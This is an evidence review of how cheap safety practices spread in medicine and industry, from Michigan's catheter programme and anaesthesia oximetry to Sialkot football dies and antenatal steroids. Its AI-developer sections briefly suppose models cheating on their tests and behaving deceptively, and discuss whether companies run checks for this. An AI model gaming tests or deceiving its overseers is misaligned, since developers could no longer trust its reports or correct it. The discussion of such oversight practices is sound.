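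Dixon-Woods and colleagues argue in their Michigan paper that strong evidence also protected nurses, who felt safe speaking up because the research behind the checklist made it hard for doctors to criticize them for enforcing it. Matching Michigan, in England, provides a partial check on this argument. It added a recommendation to wear hats and masks, which some consultants thought had no sound evidence behind it, and which caused irritation and resistance out of proportion to the effort involved. One consultant said they would certainly not ask juniors to do it. Professional hierarchy and doubt about evidence can therefore reinforce each other, since it is much harder for a nurse to insist on a hat than on chlorhexidine.

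Support from senior staff made a difference in England too. In the transformed unit, the consultant first made senior nurses the observers, since they would feel confident enough to interrupt, and made sure they observed consultants as well as trainees. In another hospital, a nurse said the lead consultant's backing allowed nurses to order junior doctors to put on gowns and masks.

All of this evidence comes from interviews and recollections. Pronovost and colleagues did not measure compliance in Michigan, so there is no count of how often nurses stopped a procedure. Neither programme compared units that gave nurses this authority with similar units that did not. The evidence shows that hierarchy can keep people from taking a cheap precaution that everyone understands, but not how many infections result.

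### Did Keystone work, and was culture the reason?

Keystone had no control group, so comparing it with England is less fair than it first appears. If the English evaluators had compared only the rates before and after, as the Michigan team did, they would have reported a 60% fall as a success. American catheter infections had been falling since about 1990, so some of Keystone's improvement may also have been a background trend. Of the 103 Michigan units, 48 supplied no baseline data, mostly because they started work immediately.

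Pronovost and colleagues acknowledged that their design weakened any causal claim. In support of a causal effect, they noted that infections kept falling the longer units took part, and that nobody had reported similarly large drops outside Michigan at the time. Among the 53 units with continuous data, the estimated reduction after 16 to 18 months was 85%, larger than the main result.

Later studies with control groups give stronger evidence that the effect was real. According to Dixon-Woods and colleagues, Lipitz-Snyderman and colleagues compared 95 Keystone hospitals with 364 others in the surrounding region and found that deaths in hospital fell in the Keystone group relative to the others. The difference in deaths within 30 days was not statistically significant. Keystone units were also working to prevent pneumonia and improve communication, so any lives saved may not have been due to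 the catheter precautions.

The best test is a randomized trial of 45 intensive care units in 35 hospitals outside the Keystone project, reported in Marsteller, Sexton and Hsu (2012), *A multicenter, phased, cluster-randomized controlled trial to reduce central line–associated bloodstream infections*. One group of hospitals started the programme in March 2007 and the other waited until October. Infections fell by more than the background trend in the hospitals using the programme, which answers most of the objection that Keystone's results just reflected a general decline in infections. But the hospitals received the precautions and the culture programme together, so the trial can't show whether the culture programme contributed anything.

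In *Recipes for checklists and bundles*, Chopra and Shojania suspect that efforts to improve teamwork may not have contributed much. They cite studies in which chlorhexidine and a full sterile drape, without any work on teamwork, reduced infections about as much as the whole package did. Better teamwork could then be a by-product of these programmes rather than the reason they work. The results in England fit this reading well, since infections fell by 60% although few units adopted the cultural measures.

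They also explain how an organization can make adoption depend less on culture. Once someone persuades the hospital to buy chlorhexidine instead of the older antiseptic, doctors use it because nothing else is on the shelf. Keystone did something similar. At the launch, only 13 of its 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits. The project leaders wrote to the chief executives asking them to stock it, and six weeks later 56 hospitals had it somewhere in the building and 43 had it on the catheter carts.

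The organization still mattered here, but through a purchasing decision rather than ward norms. Other precautions can't simply be bought and stocked. Somebody has to ask every day whether a patient still needs the catheter, and a nurse has to speak up when a doctor skips the drape. Chopra and Shojania accept that these precautions depend on continuing cooperation. In the English units, too, doctors varied in how promptly they removed catheters, even where hand washing was consistently good. So culture seems to matter most for precautions that people must choose to carry out each time.

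Recorded infection rates also depend partly on how often doctors test, because a unit that takes more blood samples will find more infections. Doctors who believe they have dealt with the problem may take fewer samples, which lowers the recorded rate even if patients are no safer. Chopra and Shojania think this could explain some of the English decline. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* also notes that units in Matching Michigan varied substantially in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections. In response, specialists from several disciplines formed a group in 2011 to create a standard national surveillance system. The same doubt applies to Keystone, but less to the mortality study, because deaths don't depend on how many samples a doctor takes.

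### One hospital, two departments

Michigan and England are in countries with different histories, which complicates comparing them. A Dutch study avoids this problem by looking at neighbouring departments. Between 2006 and 2009, colorectal surgery teams in 33 hospitals joined a national project to introduce Enhanced Recovery After Surgery, a set of measures that help patients recover faster. For example, staff avoid surgical drains, get patients sitting up on the day of the operation and let them eat the next day. The project shortened hospital stays. Most of the measures apply equally well to other abdominal surgery, and research had supported many of them in gynaecology for years.

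de Groot, Maessen and colleagues (2018), in *Interdepartmental Spread of Innovations*, examined whether gynaecologists in the same hospitals had picked the programme up. They took ten hospitals whose colorectal teams had been in the project and 13 whose teams had not, and went through the records of 684 women who had major gynaecological surgery in 2012 and 2013. For each hospital they checked ten of the programme's measures, and counted a measure as in use if at least 70% of patients received it.

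Gynaecology departments used an average of 29.3% of the measures in the project hospitals and 28.9% in the other hospitals. Patients took 3.9 days to recover in the project hospitals and 4.2 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain, and their hospital stays were about the same length. The gynaecologists and colorectal surgeons regularly operated together. In three of the 23 hospitals their patients shared a ward, but none of those three used as many as half of the measures.

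The features of the practice do not easily explain this, since the measures were the same, their benefits were quick to see, and experienced colleagues were close by. De Groot and colleagues suggest that the knowledge did not spread because Dutch hospitals are divided into separate departments. They contrast their result with that of Labgaa and colleagues, who found that parts of the programme spread from colorectal to liver surgery in a hospital where one team in a single department treated both groups of patients. If this is right, the culture that matters is that of the team or department, and a hospital can have several such cultures.

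The features of a practice still help to explain which measures gynaecologists used. Both groups of hospitals commonly left out drains and bowel preparation, and used local painkillers. Measures for the days after the operation were much rarer. A surgeon can decide not to insert a drain, but getting a patient into a chair three times a day takes continuing work from the ward staff. The boundary between departments helps to explain why the neighbouring department's project made no difference in gynaecology.

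The study is limited because the researchers relied on old medical records, which may omit some care, and did not randomly assign hospitals to the project. They also lacked consistent information on whether the colorectal teams were still following the programme by 2012. If those teams had returned to their old habits, the gynaecologists had less to copy. Even so, the results make it unlikely that the project shortened gynaecology patients' recovery by as much as a day.

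### What the view predicts for AI developers

For AI developers, this view predicts large differences between companies that can use the same techniques at the same low cost. A technique should spread where respected senior researchers insist on it and colleagues regard skipping it as poor work. It should fail to spread elsewhere, even if it is just as effective there.

Practices should also differ between teams within each company. Suppose the team that trains a company's main chatbot starts checking every training run for signs that the model is cheating on its tests. The Dutch result suggests that a separate team building a coding model could go years without doing the same, even if the two teams often work together. The company could then truthfully say that it uses the check, which would mislead anyone who assumed that every team did.

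On this view, compliance should depend on who can stop the work. If an engineer notices the night before a release that colleagues have skipped a safety test, the result will depend on whether that engineer can delay the release and what happens to people who do. Both should matter much less for a technique that the company can build into the software all its teams use, which is like stocking only chlorhexidine. Culture would still affect whether the company builds the technique in, but engineers would not have to remember to use it.

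Keystone's methods may be hard to reproduce between AI companies. Its units compared their infection rates every month and discussed their failures with each other. AI developers are commercial rivals and have more reason to keep such information private. They also lack an agreed measure as simple as infections per 1,000 catheter-days, and the English experience suggests that people who distrust a measure will ignore it when it makes them look bad.

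One difficulty is that the view can explain almost any pattern. Local culture should make developers differ, but pressure to copy peers should make them alike, so both a split and a rapid convergence could count as support. The view becomes testable if it predicts when developers will adopt a technique. If peer pressure drives adoption, they should adopt the technique soon after a company they respect does so openly, even if the technique's cost, the evidence for it and the penalties for neglecting it haven't changed. If they adopt it only when one of those things changes, culture is probably not the main cause.

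## The view that incentives decide

Supporters of the incentive explanation hold that a practice spreads or stalls depending on whether the people who bear its burdens also benefit from it. As they would expect, years of government pressure probably helped English hospitals reduce catheter infections.

The burden of a safety practice is often time or trouble, and the gain can be money, an easier day or protection from lawsuits. The view that incentives decide is informative only if an outsider could identify these burdens and gains before seeing whether the practice spread. If peace of mind and colleagues' respect also count as incentives, the view explains everything the cultural view does but makes no distinct predictions.

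### Anaesthesia monitoring

In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3% of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12% of the malpractice payouts (Eichhorn, 2020, *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*). In the worst cases, patients went without oxygen for minutes before anyone noticed, for example because a breathing tube was in the gullet instead of the windpipe. Some anaesthetists still left the room while a ventilator kept the patient breathing.

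The hospitals' insurer, CRICO, prompted the response. Jeffrey Cooper, a member of the committee Eichhorn chaired, recalls in PSQH's *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership* that insurers and doctors' organizations generally dealt with malpractice costs by fighting claims and lobbying to limit payouts. CRICO's head of loss prevention instead asked the anaesthesia chiefs to prevent the injuries. The committee reviewed the closed claims, concluded that the most common failing was poor patient monitoring, and wrote minimum standards in 1985. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) describes them as mandatory and affordable, and reports that the expected resistance never appeared.

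One reason for the calm was that the committee had asked for little. Most anaesthetists already did most of what the standards required, such as taking regular blood pressure readings. The committee left out the pulse oximeter, a device that shines light through the skin to measure how much oxygen the blood carries. Cooper writes that the members expected influential older colleagues to object to the device, and that the omission almost split the committee.

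Oximetry spread quickly anyway. Eichhorn recalls that the devices were just coming into wider use in early 1986. That October the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards that "encouraged" oximetry, and in 1989 it required continuous oximetry. These are dates for the rules, not for how many anaesthetists used the device, but three years is still very fast compared with most practices described so far.

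Anaesthetists had two strong incentives to use the new monitors. The society chose to call its rules "standards of care" instead of guidelines, so an anaesthetist who injured a patient while wilfully ignoring them was sure to lose in court. Insurers also cut premiums for those who used the monitors. Turpin (1990), in *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, lists the offers by state. From 1987, one large Massachusetts insurer gave 15% to 20% discounts to anaesthetists who followed the national standards and used both oximetry and capnography, which measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. By 1990 the discount was worth about $3,400 a year on a premium of $17,219. In Texas the discount grew from 6% in 1987 to 25%. Insurers in Alabama, Indiana and Louisiana offered 20%.

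This matches the incentive view closely, because the people who had to change their habits received the discount. But the Harvard standards came before the discounts, which weakens the case. Eichhorn also says that many anaesthetists, perhaps most, had adopted their own versions of several of the ideas before the national rules appeared. In Colorado, one insurer issued voluntary safety guidelines without offering a discount, and claims there fell too. The oximeter also fits Rogers's attributes well, because it takes almost no further work once the clip is on the patient's finger, and the anaesthetist sees the result immediately.

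Insurers' falling costs can't settle the matter either. At Harvard, premiums dropped by 33% in 1989 alone. Pierce (1989), in *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining*, gave considerable credit to standards and monitoring devices, but called the causes "hotly debated" and listed better training and better-qualified practitioners among the alternatives. The claims data are also rough. Pierce counted 27 major claims for oxygen starvation at the Massachusetts insurer in the 18 months to the end of 1986, while Turpin gives an average of six to eight a year for 1975 to 1987.

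### The Danish oximetry trial

Moller and colleagues tested oximetry in Denmark after it had become standard in America. They randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have an oximeter or not, during the operation and in the recovery room. *Safety Persists as ASA Meeting Theme* (Holzman, Polk and colleagues, 1991) reports that the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, which had campaigned for better monitoring, supported the trial and that two of its leaders were co-authors. Any bias from these ties should have favoured the device.

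Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014), in *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, set out the results in a review of all the randomized trials:

| | With oximeter | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Staff detected low blood oxygen | 7.9% | 0.4% |
| One or more complications after surgery | 10% | 9.4% |
| Died in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Deaths possibly due to anaesthesia | 3 | 4 |

Staff with oximeters found far more cases of low oxygen and treated them, but their patients did no better. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 9.5% to 8%, so it probably did not miss a large reduction in complications.

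The Danish study could easily have missed a reduction in major accidents, the benefit that insurers cared about. Eichhorn's earlier review of about a million healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals had found 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia, or roughly one in 90,000. At that rate, there was only about a one-in-nine chance of at least one such accident among the 10,490 Danish patients without oximeters. Only one of the 11 Harvard accidents happened after the standards took effect, but with so few accidents the improvement was not statistically significant.

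Oximetry therefore became routine without a trial showing that it saved lives, and has remained so even after a large trial failed to show a benefit. Magnesium sulphate had much stronger evidence behind it but spread more slowly. The benefit to the user seems to predict this difference in speed better than the strength of the evidence. But that benefit was more than financial. In the Danish trial, 80% of the anaesthetists said they felt more secure with an oximeter, and 18% believed it had helped them avoid a serious event. Anaesthetists might have bought the device for that reason even without a discount.

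### Profits from surgical complications

Anaesthetists' insurers lost money when patients came to harm, but American hospitals could earn more. Eappen and colleagues (2013), in *Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances*, analysed the accounts for 34,256 surgical patients discharged in 2010 from a non-profit group of 12 hospitals in the southern United States. Of these, 1,820 (5.3%) had at least one major complication.

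The main measure was the contribution margin, which is what the hospital receives for a patient minus the costs that vary with that patient's treatment, such as drugs and supplies. It leaves out fixed costs, such as the building, which the hospital pays with or without the patient.

| Average per patient | With complications | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution margin, private insurance | $55,953 | $16,936 |
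| Contribution margin, Medicare | $3,629 | $1,880 |
| Contribution margin, all patients | $15,726 | $7,642 |
| Total margin (after fixed costs), all patients | −$6,422 | $1,013 |

Surgical complications lowered the contribution margin for patients who paid their own bills and for those on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. For privately insured patients, the margin was 3.3 times as high with a complication as without one. That is 230% higher, not "330% higher" as the Harvard Gazette's *Patients with surgical complications provide greater hospital profit margins* (2013) reported.

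The last two rows of the table support opposite conclusions, and which one applies depends on whether the hospital can fill the freed bed. A patient with a complication stays longer and uses more of the building and staff, so complications lose money once the hospital assigns each patient a share of fixed costs. But preventing a complication doesn't reduce those fixed costs. If the hospital can't fill the bed, it loses the extra contribution margin that the complication would have brought in, an average of $39,017 for a privately insured patient. To make up that loss, it would need to treat two or three more privately insured patients without complications. It might manage this if it has a waiting list, but not if it is half empty.

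Eappen, the lead author, concluded that the American system "perversely penalized" hospitals for reducing harm. The accounts show a badly designed incentive, but not whether anyone responded to it. Eappen and colleagues did not examine whether hospitals with more to lose made less effort to prevent complications. Surgeons and nurses don't receive the hospital's margin, and many managers may never have calculated it. Most of Michigan's intensive care units joined the Keystone project and worked hard to prevent catheter infections when insurers commonly still paid extra for treating them. A hospital's profit on complications may discourage it from spending on prevention, but it evidently doesn't stop staff from taking cheap precautions.

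### Why Medicare's refusal to pay had so little effect

Medicare tried to remove part of this incentive in October 2008. It pays hospitals a fixed sum for each stay, based on the patient's diagnoses, and a complication can move the stay into a higher-paying category. Under the new policy, hospitals could no longer claim the higher payment for certain complications that patients acquired there, including bloodstream infections from central venous catheters and urinary infections from bladder catheters.

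*Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) tested whether Medicare's policy of not paying for preventable infections reduced them, using records from 398 hospitals or health systems. The study compared infection trends before and after October 2008, when the policy began, with pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the policy did not cover, as a control. After the change, the rate of bloodstream infections was 1.00 times what the earlier trend predicted, the rate of urinary infections 1.03 times, and the rate of pneumonia 0.99 times. None of these ratios differs from 1 by more than chance could explain. Hospitals with a larger share of Medicare patients had more money at stake, but their infection rates did not improve any more than those of other hospitals.

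Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Waters and colleagues (2015) used a different national database and found that both kinds of catheter infection declined somewhat faster after the policy began. Even by their figures, the change was modest for a policy meant to end hospitals' profit from their mistakes.

The penalty rarely reduced what hospitals were paid. Many patients who catch an infection in hospital are already very ill, and another diagnosis on the bill often justifies the higher payment even when the infection is not counted. Meddings and colleagues (2012) searched Michigan's billing records for 2009 and found that the rule on urinary infections had reduced the payment for 25 of 781,343 hospital stays. A manager who knew that figure would have had no financial reason to respond to the rule.

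The policy also relied on billing codes. A hospital lost money only if it recorded that the patient had an infection, that a catheter had caused it, and that the patient did not have it on arrival. Billing staff work mainly from doctors' notes, which often fail to mention the catheter. Hospitals could therefore avoid the penalty without preventing any infections, even if nobody intended to cheat. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using infection-control records instead of bills, so changes in coding could not appear as improvements in their data.

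Infections were also already falling. By 2008 many hospitals had adopted the precautions that Keystone promoted, and some states required hospitals to publish their infection rates, so a small payment rule had little room to reduce infections further.

The Medicare result is weak evidence against the incentive view because the policy hardly changed any incentives. It does count against a simpler version, in which any financial penalty on an organization will change what its staff do. In the 2010 accounts that Eappen and colleagues studied, Medicare patients with complications still brought in a higher contribution margin than those without, even though the policy was already in force. Those complications only partly overlapped with Medicare's list. But the gain on a Medicare patient was $1,749, far less than the gain on a privately insured one, so even a complete ban on extra Medicare payments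 would have left most of the financial incentive in place.

The penalty also did not reach the people who inserted and looked after the catheters. The hospital would lose the money, but a doctor who skipped the sterile drape would still save a few minutes. None of the hospital studies tested whether it matters that the penalty falls on the hospital rather than its staff.

### The football makers of Sialkot

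Economists have tested this view in factories. The city of Sialkot in Pakistan makes about 30 million footballs a year. Most are sewn from 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which a worker cuts from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a press. Hexagons fit together neatly, but pentagons leave gaps, and cutters were wasting 20% to 24% of each sheet. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes how two members of the project designed a die that packs the pentagons more tightly. The new die raised the yield from about 250 pentagons a sheet to at least 272.

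The saving was worth about 1% of total costs, in an industry where profits average 8%. Even if the die doubled cutting time, which was a cautious assumption, the typical firm would recover the full cost of switching in 43 days. In May 2012 the researchers gave the $300 die to 35 randomly chosen firms. They expected quick adoption and planned to study how the idea spread to the other firms. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

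When the researchers asked the other firms why they had not adopted the new die, the most common answer was that employees resisted it. More than 90% of firms in the city paid cutters by the piece, and the die slowed them down, at least while they were learning. Cutters who used it would earn less, and the owner would keep all the savings. Some cutters told their employers that the die didn't work well. One of the largest firms paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus. It had not been given a die, but it bought 40 of them.

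That pattern could have been a coincidence, so Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment in September 2013. They randomly divided the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business into two groups. Owners in one group got a reminder of the benefits and the offer of another demonstration. In the other group, the researchers also explained the conflict over pay to the owner. They then offered $150 to one cutter and $120 to one printer, about a month's earnings, if they could show the owner that they were able to use the die. (Printers were included because the new layout slightly changed their work too.)

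Each group had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five firms in the payment group were using it, and none in the other group were. If the payments had made no difference, all five adopters would have been in the payment group only about one time in 50.

Let *B* be what the organization gains from a practice, and *c* what it costs the person who carries it out. The two are jointly better off whenever *B* is greater than *c*. But the worker has a reason to cooperate only if the owner passes on a payment *t* that is greater than *c*, and the owner profits only if *t* is less than *B*. At the median firm, *B* was about $413 a month, and a single payment of $270 was often enough. Owners could have recovered that money within three weeks, yet they had not offered it. Atkin and colleagues suggest that owners had not thought of doing so, or that they felt changing how they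 paid people was not worth the trouble. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

This is the best evidence for the incentive view because so little else differed between the groups. All the firms were in the same city and had the same free die and the same information about its benefits. The researchers randomly chose which workers got the offer and could observe directly whether a firm used the die. In the anaesthesia case, by contrast, the lawsuits, the discounts, a new device and a campaign by respected doctors all arrived within a few years of each other.

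Some doubts remain, partly because the sample was very small. The payment group also heard an explanation that the other group did not, so a few owners may have responded to that rather than the money. And the cutter had to demonstrate the die in front of the owner, which made it hard to keep claiming that it didn't work. Atkin and colleagues argue that neither greater awareness of the die nor a subsidy for the cost of switching explains the results. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* adds that adoption was unrelated to firm size, football quality or staff ability.

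### How far a factory resembles a hospital

Amit Khandelwal, one of the economists, argues in Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics making soccer ball production more efficient* that employees whose interests differ from the owner's are common everywhere, and that owners may need to share the benefits of a new technology to get truthful reports about it. The second point applies more strongly to expert organizations, because a hospital manager who hears from a surgeon that a new precaution is slow and pointless usually has no way to check, whereas a factory owner can count the pentagons in a sheet.

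But the comparison has limits. The typical Sialkot firm had 25 employees and made one simple product. Many doctors and nurses earn a salary, so a slower procedure affects their time and patience more than their pay. They also care what happens to their patients, whereas a cutter has no particular reason to care about wasted artificial leather. That concern should make experts more willing to accept an inconvenient precaution, though it may help less when the benefit is as hard to see as it is with magnesium sulphate.

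The die also saved money, and the owner could see the saving within weeks. A safety practice prevents harm that might never have happened, so *B* is uncertain, and much of it goes to people outside the organization. The experiment shows that a conflict over who pays can block even an improvement that plainly benefits the owner. It does not measure how often such a conflict is the reason a hospital precaution fails.

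Payments to professionals can work, at least for training. Cooper reports in a letter to PSQH that Harvard's anaesthesia chiefs later asked the insurer to reward colleagues who took a one-day simulator course in handling emergencies. Participants who also complete some briefer activities now pay premiums 35% lower than those who don't take part. As with the Sialkot payment, the individual gets the reward, and only after doing something others can verify. However, nobody tested the scheme in a randomized trial, and attendance at a one-day course is easier to verify than a precaution repeated with every patient.

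### Whose deadline a technique threatens

Applied to AI developers, the view suggests asking whose deadline or bonus an alignment technique threatens, as well as what it costs the company. Suppose a check for deceptive behaviour adds 0.1% to the computing bill for a new model but takes four days, and the product team's bonuses depend on releasing the model by the end of the month. The technique is low-tax for the company, but the delay could cost the team's manager a bonus. The view predicts that the manager will look for reasons to shorten or skip the check, and that senior executives will hear that its results are unreliable.

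The same check should spread easily if a separate team runs it on its own computing budget while the product team keeps working. It should also spread if the company judges the product team partly on whether it completed the check. Neither arrangement changes the technique or its total cost, so a developer could test the prediction much as the economists did, by changing only who bears the burden.

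Penalties on the company should work only when they are large enough to notice and managers pass them down to the people doing the work. A fine that the legal department pays would not reduce the product manager's bonus. If the penalty depends on what the company itself reports, the company may improve its reports more than its models, as could happen with Medicare's billing codes. Competition between developers adds to the pressure because they lose more from each delay. On this view, though, even a company with no close rival would neglect some low-cost techniques if the people who had to use them lost out by doing so.

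## The view that slow uptake is often justified

Experts are sometimes right to wait before adopting a new practice, though the explanations based on features, culture and incentives mostly treat slowness as a mistake. Cognition and Culture's *The spread of medical innovations*, a short response to Gawande's essay on ether and antisepsis, cited a survey of a leading medical journal in which more articles overturned standard practices than confirmed them. It suggested that such results might both explain and justify doctors' reluctance to adopt new practices.

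Justifying slow uptake is different from explaining it, though. Waiting could often be the right decision even if doctors wait for other reasons, such as habit or inconvenience.

### The argument for waiting

The sceptic's argument has four premises:

1. Early studies tend to overstate how well a practice works.
2. A practice that helps in one setting may do nothing, or cause harm, in another.
3. Staff have limited attention, so effort spent on one practice comes at the expense of others.
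4. Once people adopt a practice, it is hard to get them to stop.

The conclusion is that waiting for better evidence can prevent more harm than it causes.

Early studies can make useless practices look proven. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers test 100 new practices, of which 20 work. Good trials might detect 16 of those 20. At the usual 5% rate of false alarms, four of the 80 useless practices would also appear to work, so a fifth of the "proven" practices would be useless. If the researchers instead used before-and-after comparisons that mistook a background trend for a real effect 30% of the time, 24 useless practices would appear to work. Even if the comparisons also detected the same 16 good ones, 24 of the 40 "proven" practices would be useless.

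The value of delay can also be calculated. Let *p* be the probability that a practice works, *b* the deaths it prevents each year if it does, and *h* the deaths it causes each year if it doesn't, through side effects or by displacing better care. A decisive trial will take *T* years. If the trial shows that the practice fails, staff will keep using it for another *L* years anyway. The expected number of lives saved by adopting now instead of waiting for the trial is

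*pbT* − (1 − *p*)*h*(*T* + *L*).

Suppose a practice has a 70% chance of working, and a trial to find out takes five years. It would save 10 lives a year if it works (*b*) and lose 10 a year if it doesn't (*h*). If staff would drop a failed practice as soon as the trial ended, adopting it now saves 35 − 15 = 20 lives on average. If they would keep using it for ten more years, adopting it now loses 45 − 35 = 10 lives on average. So it can be better to wait even when a practice will probably work. But if the practice can do almost no harm, *h* is close to zero and there is little reason to wait.

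### How often established practices fail

Much of this argument is based on *A decade of reversal* (2013), by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, which surveyed every original article that one high-impact journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 found a reversal, meaning that the practice was no better than a lesser standard of care. Another 138 reaffirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

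Later surveys found lower rates. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, counted 396 reversals, or 13% of all the randomized trials they examined. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 in cancer journals, or 4% of trials. Those percentages include trials of new practices, which could not count as reversals. Dividing by tests of established practices alone gives a fairer comparison:

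| Survey | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 495 | 64 | 13% |

These figures don't measure the share of all medical practices that don't work, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and editors may prefer surprising results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established even if doctors used it only occasionally outside trials. They found systematic reviews confirming just over half of the reversals.

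One of their examples is a cheap safety practice, fitting stroke patients with tight elastic stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. National guidelines recommended the stockings, although few trials had tested them in these patients. In a 2009 trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings had clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't. Adverse events were more common with the stockings, at 5% compared with 1%.

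The surveys support the claim that waiting is often wise, but they weaken the claim that doctors do wait, since every practice on these lists came into use before a trial overturned it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues add that doctors are slow to abandon such practices and resist doing so, which supports the fourth premise. If doubt about evidence were the main cause of slow uptake, well-tested practices should spread faster than poorly tested ones. Pulse oximetry and magnesium sulphate showed the reverse, though the Dutch medication recommendations fit the prediction better.

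### Steroids before preterm birth

For decades, doctors in rich countries have given steroids to women about to deliver very early, because the drugs help the baby's lungs mature. Hodgins (2018), in *Antenatal Corticosteroids*, cites a review of 22 trials, mainly from high-income countries, in which steroids reduced newborn deaths by about 30%. Far fewer women in poorer countries received the drugs, and from 2012 international health bodies campaigned to increase their use there.

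In 2014 Kishwar Azad and Anthony Costello called for extreme caution over antenatal corticosteroids in low-income settings. Lawn, Segre and colleagues replied in *Antenatal corticosteroids to reduce preterm deaths in low-income settings* (2014), on behalf of a group advising a United Nations commission. They thought it "extremely unlikely, statistically" that steroids would not work in African or Asian babies. They wanted hospitals everywhere to offer a single short course to women at risk of preterm birth. They judged that the balance of risks would favour treatment where many babies died and nobody knew exactly how far along a pregnancy was.

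The first results of the Antenatal Corticosteroids Trial (ACT) came out two months later and appeared in print in 2015. ACT covered nearly 100,000 births in six low- and middle-income countries. Researchers randomly assigned 101 areas either to usual care or to a programme that supplied steroids and trained health workers to identify women at risk. In the programme areas, 45% of mothers of the smallest 5% of babies received steroids, compared with 10% under usual care. But these babies died at about the same rate in both groups, and among all babies, newborn deaths were 12% higher in the programme areas (27.4 per 1,000 live births against 23.9). More mothers in the programme areas also had suspected infections.

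Most of the women the programme treated did not go on to give birth early. *Antenatal corticosteroids for women at risk of imminent preterm birth* reports that only 16% of the women who received steroids had a baby in the smallest 5%, the trial's stand-in for preterm birth. Ultrasound was generally unavailable, so health workers estimated the stage of pregnancy from the woman's last period and the size of her womb.

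The size of the harm is uncertain. The programme raised the share of all women given steroids from 2% to 12%, so 3.5 extra deaths per 1,000 births would mean about one death for every 29 additional women treated. That is surprisingly high for a short course of a familiar drug, and some other part of the programme may account for some of it. Chance may too, since the margin of error ran from a 2% increase in deaths to a 22% increase.

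The World Health Organization (WHO) then ran a trial with much stricter entry criteria, reported in *Antenatal dexamethasone for early preterm birth in low-resource countries* (2020). It enrolled 2,852 women at 29 hospitals in Bangladesh, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. Doctors confirmed the stage of pregnancy by ultrasound and included only women they expected to give birth within 48 hours. The hospitals also had to provide a minimum standard of newborn care. Of the babies whose mothers received the steroid dexamethasone, 19.6% died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% in the placebo group. Treating 25 women prevented about one death, though the true number could be from 14 to 110. The trial's monitors stopped it early because of the benefit, and stopping a trial early for this reason tends to make effects look larger than they are.

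The two results are compatible, because ACT tested a programme for spreading a drug and the WHO trial tested the drug in suitable patients. In the WHO trial, 90% of the babies exposed to the steroid were born preterm. Suppose treatment prevents four deaths per 100 women who are about to deliver early. If only 16 of every 100 treated women are about to deliver early, it prevents 0.64 deaths per 100 women treated. Fewer than eight extra deaths per 1,000 women treated by mistake would cancel that benefit. This calculation leaves out differences in newborn care, but it shows how a programme can cause harm with an effective drug if it selects patients poorly.

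Researchers are still working out which women at risk of preterm birth should get steroids. Burnet Institute's *WHO ACTION-III trial* describes a trial of steroids for women at risk of delivering at 34 to 36 weeks. The trial is scheduled to run from 2022 to 2026.

### The BetterBirth trial

A checklist is much less likely than steroids to harm patients directly, so the question is whether it does enough good to be worth the effort.

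WHO's Safe Childbirth Checklist covers 28 practices, such as washing hands, taking the mother's blood pressure and giving the drug oxytocin after delivery to prevent heavy bleeding. Gawande and other researchers tested it in the BetterBirth trial, in 120 government health facilities in Uttar Pradesh, India. They paired the facilities by size, location and type, and randomly chose one from each pair to receive eight months of coaching. Coaches made an average of 42 day-long visits to each chosen facility, at first twice a week and eventually once a month.

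*Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes* (Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues, 2020) describes the coaches as nurses who watched deliveries, gave feedback and helped staff solve problems, for example by pressing managers for missing supplies. They did not teach clinical skills. The programme provided no money and no supplies except paper copies of the checklist.

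Independent observers recorded 18 of the practices at 30 of the facilities. Researchers also followed up about 157,000 births across the whole trial to see what happened to mothers and babies in the first week:

| | Coached facilities | Comparison facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Practices performed, 2 months after the start | 72.8% | 41.7% |
| Practices performed, 12 months after the start | 61.7% | 43.9% |
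| Proper hand hygiene, 2 months | 35.3% | 0.6% |
| Proper hand hygiene, 12 months | 12.4% | 0.6% |
| Baby stillborn or died within 7 days | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Death of mother or baby, or severe complication for the mother | 15.1% | 15.3% |

Compliance rose sharply but fell back after the coaching ended, and there was no detectable effect on health. The margin of error on the last row runs from a 17% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit, but does not quite rule out the 15% reduction the researchers had hoped for.

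One likely reason is that many of the practices help only if somebody acts on the results. At two months, staff took the mother's blood pressure in 68% of births in coached facilities and 7% in comparison facilities. But of the 2,563 women observed at that stage, only four received magnesium sulphate, which is given to prevent seizures in women with dangerously high blood pressure. Three of the four were in comparison facilities. Hand hygiene should work without a further step, but staff skipped it in most births even at the height of the coaching. Observers worked only in the daytime, and staff may have been less careful when nobody was watching.

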